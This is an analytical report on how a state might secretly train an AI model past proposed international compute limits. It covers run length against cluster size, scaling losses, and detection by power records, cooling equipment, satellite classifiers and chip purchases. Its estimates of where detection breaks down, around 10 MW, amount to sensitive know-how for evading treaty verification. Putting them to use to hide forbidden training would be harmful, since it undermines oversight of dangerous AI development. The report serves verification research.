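# Cluster size against run duration in covert AI training: how the chance of detection depends on both

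## Background: training compute, chips and agreements that limit them

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A state that joined such an agreement could still try to train a forbidden model in secret. It would have to decide how large a computing cluster to use, and training would take longer with fewer chips. Both the size of the cluster and the length of the run affect the chance of detection. In this report, the *cheater* is the party that trains in secret, and the *verifier* is the rival government or international agency that tries to catch it.

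No agreement of this kind is in force as of December 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) still treated all such texts as proposals. So there is no record of violations to study, and any estimate has to start from the proposed limits and the training runs that companies carry out openly.

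### What a training run uses up

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, computers feed the model data (mostly text, for a language model), measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments of text. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total for a run is its *compute budget*, written C.

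A common rule of thumb puts C at six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count. FLOP measures the total amount of computation. Some proposals also limit its speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

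The usual figures for training compute leave out the experiments that a developer runs before the final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, counts only the final run. A cheater who did not already have a working recipe would need to experiment too, so C is best read as a minimum.

AI training uses specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them wired together. A standard reference chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents may therefore hold far fewer than 100,000 physical chips if they are recent. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) is Colossus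 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

No cluster reaches its peak speed in practice. Chips sit idle when they are waiting for data from memory or other chips, or when something breaks. A run's *utilisation* is the share of peak speed it achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run.

### Why the proposals limit compute, and where they set the limit

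Compute is easier to check than a model's dangerous abilities, which an agreement against dangerous AI would ideally limit directly. A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and an outsider may never learn of the model. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier development takes thousands of them. The supply chain is also narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, prefer accounting for compute to accounting for electricity or algorithms, which have broader uses.

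Training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, which is one reason they set the limit low. Algorithms and data also improve each year, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. A limit that is safe when governments sign an agreement may be too high a few years later, so Scher and colleagues' draft agreement also restricts research into algorithms and allows the parties to change the thresholds.

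Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of the proposals name a ceiling. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest.

| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Limits on cluster speed |
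|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring from 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban from 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban from 10^20 |

Scher and colleagues add a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the training a developer gives a model after the main run.

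These numbers mean little without some real models beside them. The strictest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), two models that anyone can download. The 10^25 ceiling falls a little below Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024 and which Epoch AI puts at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP; its estimate for Claude Opus 4, a year later, is about 1.5 × 10^26. As for 10^27, that is enough to repeat the whole training of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, a million times, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

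The highest ceiling is roughly equal to the compute used in the largest training runs of 2026. Until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run was that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) for GPT-1 in 2018. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, companies would be well past 10^27 FLOP within a year.

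An agreement like Miotti's or Aguirre's would stop developers about where they are now. The other two drafts are stricter and would forbid new runs of a size that was ordinary two years ago. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Under the stricter drafts, a cheater would only need to repeat work that many companies have already done.

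### From a compute budget to a run length

Suppose a cluster has N H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of s operations per second, and the run achieves a utilisation of u. The cluster then performs N × u × s useful operations every second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so over T years it performs

C = N × T × u × s × 3.16 × 10^7.

Everything on the right except N and T is fixed once the cheater has settled on its methods. Dividing through by those fixed terms gives the budget in *chip-years*, written K:

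K = C / (u × s × 3.16 × 10^7).

One chip-year is the work that one H100-equivalent does in a year at the assumed utilisation. With s = 10^15 and u = 0.4 it comes to about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP, so a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 79,000 chip-years. And since K = N × T, the length of the run is simply

T = K / N.

Twice the chips, half the time. The table applies this to the three ceilings.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | 10^27 FLOP (79,000 chip-years) | 10^25 FLOP (790 chip-years) | 10^24 FLOP (79 chip-years) |
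|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 79 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100 | 790 years | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |

The entries depend on the assumed utilisation. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 106,000 chip-years at 30% utilisation and about 63,000 at 50%, which would raise every figure in that column by a third or lower it by a fifth. Real clusters also depart from T = K/N, especially very large ones on short runs, so the 42-minute figure is not a realistic run time.

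Some of these clusters exist. Colossus 2 could in principle perform 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. That is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about nine months. The Japanese games writer ずんこ。 (2026), in *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Those chips were probably newer and faster than H100s. If so, the cluster belongs above the table's second row and the run was shorter than 9.5 months.

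In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs every month. Training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice Al Ramiah's ceiling.

Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary company should limit a training run to about nine months. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer planning a longer run does better to start later with better ones. A state might be more patient, but nine months is a useful yardstick. To finish 10^27 FLOP in that time, a cheater needs about 106,000 H100-equivalents. It needs about 1,060 for 10^25 FLOP and about 106 for 10^24 FLOP.

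A lower compute ceiling keeps the world further from dangerous models, but it also lets a developer break the agreement with a much smaller cluster, which is harder for a verifier to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this problem to get worse, because algorithmic progress pushes ceilings down and better hardware fits the same compute into smaller buildings.

Existing work on verification mostly addresses the upper end of this range. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" compute use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so this definition fits a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP or higher reasonably well. It fits a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP badly, since about 320 H100s could reach that total in the same three months. Baker and colleagues deliberately excluded smaller clusters because checking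 them would intrude on more people's hardware and require more precise methods. Within their scope, the verifier has the separate task of establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for a violation.

The limits on cluster speed in the first table partly address the same difficulty. At 10^15 operations per second for each H100-equivalent, the 10^19 FLOP/s ban in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to a cluster of 10,000, and Aguirre's 10^20 to one of 100,000. With the largest cluster allowed, a developer would need 7.9 years to reach 10^27 FLOP under the first limit and 9.5 months under the second. Scher and colleagues set a much lower threshold, with monitoring beginning at 16 H100s, a cluster that would take about five years to reach even 10^24 FLOP. Rules like these slow down everyone who obeys them and make an undeclared cluster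 a violation whatever it is running, but inspectors still have to find the cluster.

A cheater with a fixed compute budget cannot make both the cluster size N and the run duration T small. A large cluster finishes in weeks but is harder to conceal while it runs. A smaller one is easier to conceal at any given moment but has to stay hidden for months or years, and over that time even a low risk of detection can add up to a high one.

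## How run length changes with cluster size

The formula T = K/N assumes that a chip is equally useful in a cluster of a hundred or a million. In practice, each chip gets less done as the cluster grows, so doubling the cluster cuts the length of a run by somewhat less than half. The formula also sets no upper limit on the length of a run, though real runs usually have one.

### What slows down a large cluster

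Most large training runs divide the data among groups of chips. Each group holds a copy of the model and works through its share of a *batch*, the text that the cluster processes between parameter updates. The groups then combine their results so that every copy receives the same update. This step sends a lot of data across the cluster and takes longer when there are more chips to connect.

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, measured the delay on H100s. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters and enlarged the cluster from 128 to 2,048 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip), keeping the work per GPU constant. The output of each GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips did about ten times as much work. Power draw per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, because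 chips waiting for data still use nearly full power.

In one test, splitting a batch of fixed size among more chips cut utilisation from 40% on 16 GPUs to under 15% on 256. The batch held only 32 examples, far fewer than a real run would use, which exaggerates the loss. But in larger tests, on 512 to 2,048 GPUs, utilisation still fell by more than 30%. Developers can recover some of the speed by splitting the model as well as the data.

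A developer could also keep the chips busy by enlarging the batch along with the cluster, but this works only up to a point. While the batch is small, doubling it halves the number of updates that the model needs to reach a given quality. Beyond the *critical batch size*, the extra text in each batch adds little, and the model needs almost as many updates as before. A standard approximation for the number of updates S at batch size B is

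S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B),

where B_crit is the critical batch size and S_min is a minimum that no batch size can beat. Once a run is close to that minimum, adding chips to process larger batches barely shortens it.

*Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit in which the critical batch size is about 22.9 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of tokens in the run. The fit comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, but model size seems to matter little. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the number of updates depends mostly on the amount of data.

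Suppose a cheater uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The fit gives a critical batch of about 13 million tokens, so the run needs about 130,000 updates. The earlier table gave 42 minutes for this budget on a million H100-equivalents, which would require more than 50 updates every second. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an update takes about 20 seconds in Meta's very large runs. A smaller model would update faster, but hardly by the factor of a thousand needed to finish in 42 minutes.

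The critical batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it on models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that it starts small, grows quickly and then levels off. A very large cluster is therefore hardest to use well at the beginning. Merrill and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them as training proceeds. Doing so let them train the smaller model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer updates.

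Longer runs are far from the batch limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that delays of this kind would cap a training run at 3 × 10^30 FLOP or more, thousands of times the highest proposed ceiling.

Hardware failures are a more ordinary problem. In synchronous training, the usual method, all the chips have to work at the same time, so when one fails, the whole cluster stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. *MoFa* (2025) notes that Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, when it trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s.

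Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures, also from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and spent 95 to 97% of its time training. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is common, the failure rate per GPU was about 40% lower than in the Llama 3 run. At 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurred every 18 minutes, compared with about every 50 minutes if the failure rate per GPU had stayed the same as at 32,000. Each restart took up to 10 minutes, and the cluster did useful work only 44% of the time. As a result, three times as many GPUs gave only about 1.4 times the speed.

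Meta's engineers then changed the method so that only the group of chips with the fault restarts while the others keep running. This cut the pause to 3 minutes and raised the useful share of time to 80%, which would make the larger cluster about 2.6 times as fast as the smaller one. Further gains may be possible, since *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs and found that its method finished 40 to 50% sooner than conventional replication, which keeps duplicate copies of the work.

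The number of failures in a run depends mainly on its chip-years, so half as many chips running for twice as long will have about as many failures. But each failure wastes more chip time in a large cluster, because more chips have to wait for the restart. Clusters of around 10,000 chips lose very little time this way. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% useful time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

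T = K/N is therefore fairly accurate up to a few tens of thousands of chips, which is more than a cheater would need for the two lower ceilings. At 100,000 chips, the error is too large to ignore. If the assumed 40% utilisation applies only between failures, a 10^27 FLOP run would take about 12 months with Meta's new method and nearly 22 without it, rather than 9.5. But failures and communication delays depend on the number of physical chips, so a cluster of newer, faster chips will lose less time than an equally powerful cluster of H100s.

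### What limits a small cluster

A model has to fit into the cluster's memory. In training, each parameter typically takes up about 16 bytes, because the chips store its value along with several numbers they use to update it. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 H100s, plus some working space. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need about 400 H100s. Memory therefore sets a minimum cluster size, but run time usually sets a higher one, since 20 H100s would take four years to reach even 10^24 FLOP.

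Chips also wear out, and there is little public evidence on how fast. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faults that corrupt a model without stopping the run, notes that heavy training can expose defects that factory tests miss. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, there would be one interruption per GPU every nine or ten years, and many interruptions have causes other than the GPU. Old chips may fail more often, but wear alone would probably not stop a run of several years if the cheater had spare parts.

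Obsolescence sets a much tighter limit. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. An earlier start leaves more time for training, but a later start buys better chips for the same money. Suppose that computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run of length L that ends at the deadline then performs an amount of computation proportional to

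L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. The same rule holds for a cheater who wants to finish a fixed piece of work as early as possible. Waiting for a week costs a week, but it shortens a run of length T by about g × T weeks. So waiting pays whenever T is longer than 1/g.

Sevilla and colleagues put the growth rate for chips at 0.28 per year, which limits a run to 3.6 years. Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips, and adding them at a rate of 0.54 per year lowers the limit to 14 to 15 months. Adding rising budgets lowers it to 6.5 months. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer also buys new chips during the run, which gives a limit of 10.2 months.

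The nine-month yardstick comes from a 2025 update by Epoch AI. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips improve by a factor of 1.35:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

Given the uncertainty in the growth rates, the limit on run length could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The rate of algorithmic progress matters most, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects estimates of a threefold to fourfold improvement per year. At fourfold, the limit would be about seven months.

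Developers do not seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the 2022 model on 95 past runs and found that the average run used chips two and a half years out of date. New chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often brings no better hardware. The model also leaves out the fact that owners can keep using their chips after a run ends. Still, the longest run in the data lasted six months, which is within all but the strictest of the model's limits, so the argument looks sound as an upper limit on run length.

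For a cheater, the limit on run length depends on how the agreement affects progress in chips and algorithms. If the cheater can get no new chips but algorithms still improve threefold a year, the limit is about 11 months. If only chips improve, it is 3.3 years, and if neither improves, there is no limit. Restrictions on algorithmic research therefore have a drawback for the verifier: they keep a ceiling from going out of date, but they also make a slow run on a small cluster more worthwhile.

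While algorithms are improving, a cheater with a small cluster may benefit from waiting before it trains. A cheater with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 7.9 years for a 10^27 FLOP training run using today's methods. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the cheater could use the improvements, it would do best to wait two years and then train for 11 months. The verifier would have a much shorter run to detect, but also two years to find the undeclared chips before training started.

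### From one training run to a research programme

A cheater with a working recipe may need only one training run. Getting ahead of everyone else also requires research, which takes many experiments and repeated training runs. The cheater may also use AI systems as researchers, and running them takes additional chips.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published *Plan A*, a list of open research questions. *Plan A* estimates that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research, would go about six times slower with a tenth of the compute for research and development. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times slower. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

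The slowdown is less than tenfold because research needs more than compute. Researchers with fewer chips can choose their experiments more carefully, and they keep what they have already learned. How much this helps is in dispute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a shortage of compute would hold back such research only at a late stage, which would suggest a smaller slowdown.

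A simple way to extend the estimate to other cluster sizes is to assume that a 1% larger cluster always shortens the project by the same percentage, γ (gamma). In symbols,

dT/T = −γ × dN/N.

Integrating both sides gives ln T = −γ ln N + constant, and therefore

T = A × N^(−γ),

where A is a constant that depends on the project. With γ = 1 this is T = K/N again, and A is the number of chip-years. To find γ from the AI Futures Project's estimate, compare a cluster of size N with one of size N/10:

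T(N/10) / T(N) = 10^γ = 6, so γ = log10(6) ≈ 0.78.

The ends of the interval, 3.5 and 8, give exponents of 0.54 and 0.90. The AI Futures Project gives a slowdown for one particular cut in compute, not an exponent, so the exponent is inferred here. If γ is 0.78, doubling the cluster shortens the project by 42% instead of 50%.

The measurements from single training runs convert into exponents in the same way.

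| Source | Increase in chips | Increase in speed | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, same work per chip | 16 times | 10 times | 0.83 |
| Fernandez and colleagues, fixed small batch | 16 times | under 6 times | under 0.65 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, whole cluster restarts | 3.1 times | 1.4 times | 0.3 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, only the faulty group restarts | 3.1 times | 2.6 times | 0.84 |
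| AI Futures Project, research programme | 10 times | 6 times (3.5 to 8) | 0.78 (0.54 to 0.90) |

Several of these values are close to 0.8 by coincidence. Fernandez and colleagues measured communication delays, Salpekar and colleagues measured time lost to failures, and a very large run would have both. For a single run, γ is close to 1 on a well-managed cluster of a few thousand chips and falls towards zero once the batch size reaches its limit.

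The figure of 0.78 for research is also much too uncertain to justify two decimal places. It rests on one group's model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish, and on a single comparison. It implies that a project with a hundredth of the compute would take 36 times as long, but a project that small might fail altogether because it lacks the chips to test its ideas at scale. For changes in compute of up to about a factor of ten, a γ between 0.54 and 0.90 is reasonable for a cheater who has to do research, and a γ of 1 is reasonable for one repeating a known recipe on a moderate number of chips. The lower γ is, the less time a cheater saves by adding chips that a verifier might notice.

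## What a larger cluster reveals: power, heat, purchases and staff

Every chip a cheater adds draws electricity, gives off heat, costs tens of thousands of dollars and makes a little more work for staff. These traces are the cluster's *signatures*. Some grow in proportion to the number of chips, and others hardly grow. They also differ in timing, since a purchase happens once, however long the run lasts, while the power load continues for as long as the chips are working.

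Detection also depends on who can see each trace, since a cheating state will not volunteer its electricity records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues divide ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules about the hardware.

### Power

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded a mean peak of 696 watts in stress tests. A server with four H100s can draw up to 3,520 watts including its ordinary processors, or 880 watts per H100. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for sizing data centres, other computing equipment adds about 14%, which brings the total to 1 kilowatt (kW) per H100. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20 to 40%.

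A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts (MW) for the computing equipment and 12 to 14 MW for the whole site. A cluster of 100,000 needs 120 to 140 MW in total. A simpler rule in Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, gives 140 MW.

Power rises almost in proportion to the number of chips, but newer chips do more work per watt. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB200 chips deliver 1.9 times the throughput of its older H100s in a data centre limited to 150 MW. At the Nebraska site described in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the computing equipment draws 237 MW for an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kW each. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 it will draw 395 MW for 904,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.44 kW each.

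If a detection method only finds sites above a certain power, the largest cluster it can miss grows each year as computing becomes more energy-efficient, unless the method improves. A verifier that can find every site above 10 MW will find any cluster of more than about 10,000 H100s. At Omaha's projected efficiency for 2028, the same 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

An electricity utility can see a cluster's load directly. A training cluster draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use more power during working hours. The load also shows whether the chips are busy, because an idle H100 draws only about 73 watts, a tenth of its peak.

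Many lawful sites have similar loads, which makes the verifier's job harder. Koopmanschap and Barten collected figures for three cluster sizes and took their data-centre counts from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous load | Data centres worldwide above that load | Other sites with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
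| 1,000 | 1 MW | roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone |

The range for 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval. Pilz and Heim thought it was probably too low, because their data lacked many Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for themselves. The middle row gives only lower and upper bounds because they published no count for 1 MW. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

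The geometric midpoints of the two ranges that Pilz and Heim published are about 670 data centres above 10 MW and 17,000 above 0.1 MW. Lowering the power threshold a hundredfold therefore raises the count 26 times, so each tenfold cut in cluster size gives the verifier about five times as many data centres to check. The number of sites to check grows even faster if hospitals and supermarkets are included.

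A 10 MW load thus puts a site on a list of perhaps a few thousand, but does not show that the site trains AI models. A verifier also needs the utility's cooperation to get its records, and can expect it only if the agreement provides for it. These records cover only grid power, but sites with their own generators leave other traces. Epoch AI identified the gas turbines at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, from satellite images, and such turbines need an air-quality permit in the United States.

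### Heat and buildings

Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat, and the machinery that removes it usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by their cooling equipment, along with rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but a state can close its airspace to them, whereas satellites can pass overhead without its permission.

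According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres and typically has an array of cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. Such equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual enough for a verifier to look more closely.

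A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents usually uses air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Central chillers serve only 3% of US commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space, so a chiller on a medium-sized building attracts no attention. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary packaged air conditioning, which 43% of US commercial buildings have, so nothing on the outside distinguishes the cluster from its surroundings.

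Real sites don't always follow this pattern. The Abilene data centre, among the largest in the world, uses long rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. A verifier would recognise it by the quantity of equipment, not the type. Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, so not every site above 10 MW currently looks distinctive from above. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

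Analysts can also estimate a cluster's size from its cooling equipment, where this is visible. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate capacity from features such as the number and diameter of the fans. At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by a permit for the site. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, provided that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the team first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too high for a building of that size.

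Satellite images can show construction before any chips arrive. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that are coarse but clear enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* covers a site close to the 10 MW mark, with an estimated 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW of power. Analysts could count 17 cooling units on the roof of one building there while its shell was still under construction.

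Infrared images can show the temperature of a running site, which ordinary photographs cannot. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart note that a data centre in use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. They also warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may confuse them with other industrial buildings.

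Ground sensors can pick up vibration and noise from compressors and fans, and are most useful for underground sites that cameras can't see. But they have to be close to the target, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. They expect even less from monitoring internet traffic, because the heavy exchange of data between chips stays inside the building.

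### Clymer's classifier and the 10 MW breaking point

The main evidence on how small a site satellites can find comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below that. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

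This fits what the cooling equipment suggests, but it rests on only four misses. A classifier with a 50% chance of spotting each small site would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW (about 3,200 to 10,000 H100s), so the true boundary could lie anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, so the perfect score for those sites is hard to interpret. Detecting ten out of ten would be statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and fifty out of fifty with a rate as low as 94%. They also do not give the false alarm rate. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, a verifier would have 10,000 innocent sites to check, many more than the number of known data centres above 10 MW.

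Recognising a data centre in an image is also different from finding it. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and existing databases as well as satellite images, and acknowledges that it could miss many sites below 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten put its coverage at 15% of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had located 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The gap is partly due to its choice to concentrate on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States. Still, a capable research group with good satellite images has yet to locate about half of the world's capacity, even though most of the industry does not hide its sites.

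Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable and that detection weakens sharply below that size. They caution that this number rests on Clymer's analysis alone, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest site a verifier could find. Intelligence agencies may well do better than open research. They also note that the estimate assumes nobody is trying to hide the site, and that the effect of concealment has been little studied. If somebody is hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that one of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

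One proposal is to combine satellite images with power records, since a site that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power. The two methods use different sources and can fail for different reasons. But both signals depend on how much power the cluster uses, so a cluster small enough to escape one method will usually be hard to detect with the other. Combining them helps most with medium or large clusters.

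A cluster that reaches the compute ceiling in nine months would need about 106 MW of computing equipment if the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP, 1 MW if it is 10^25 and 0.1 MW if it is 10^24. Only the 10^27 FLOP cluster is above the breaking point.

### Purchases

Buying chips creates records of sales, shipments and payments before the chips use any power. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. At that rate, and at 1 kW per H100, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.8 billion, one of 10,000 about $380 million and one of 100 about $3.8 million. It is hard to spend billions of dollars without banks and suppliers noticing, but $3.8 million is an ordinary business investment.

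The broadest check on purchases is a count of who owns the world's AI chips, which Epoch AI publishes as *AI Chip Owners*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. (Epoch AI's own totals suggest that these are H100-equivalents, not physical chips.)

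The 4.5 million figure covers chips that analysts could not assign to a big buyer, and is not a count of missing chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the count explains that analysts estimate total sales from chipmakers' revenue, then assign shares to the big buyers using company statements, spending figures and market research. They put the rest in a category called "Other". Much of it belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, and some to research laboratories and firms that buy their own hardware. The Chinese figure covers purchases by all companies in mainland China, and does not mean that the government owns the chips.

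The size of the remainder also depends on how chips are counted. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, analysts found in April 2026 that they had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents from "Other", around 5% of the world total.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the count to set a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They expect further work to trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips could be spread across thousands of innocent buyers, so the limit is probably far higher than the number a cheater has. A cheater could still exceed it, because the count records who owns the chips and not where they are, and a chip with a known buyer can go missing. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's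 own checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, so about 50,000 were apparently somewhere else.

The clusters that matter are tiny compared with these totals. Training with 10^27 FLOP in nine months takes about 0.5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and training with 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes 0.0005%. A count that can shift by 5% after one correction cannot rule out a cluster of either size. A verifier would need to track individual chips to do that.

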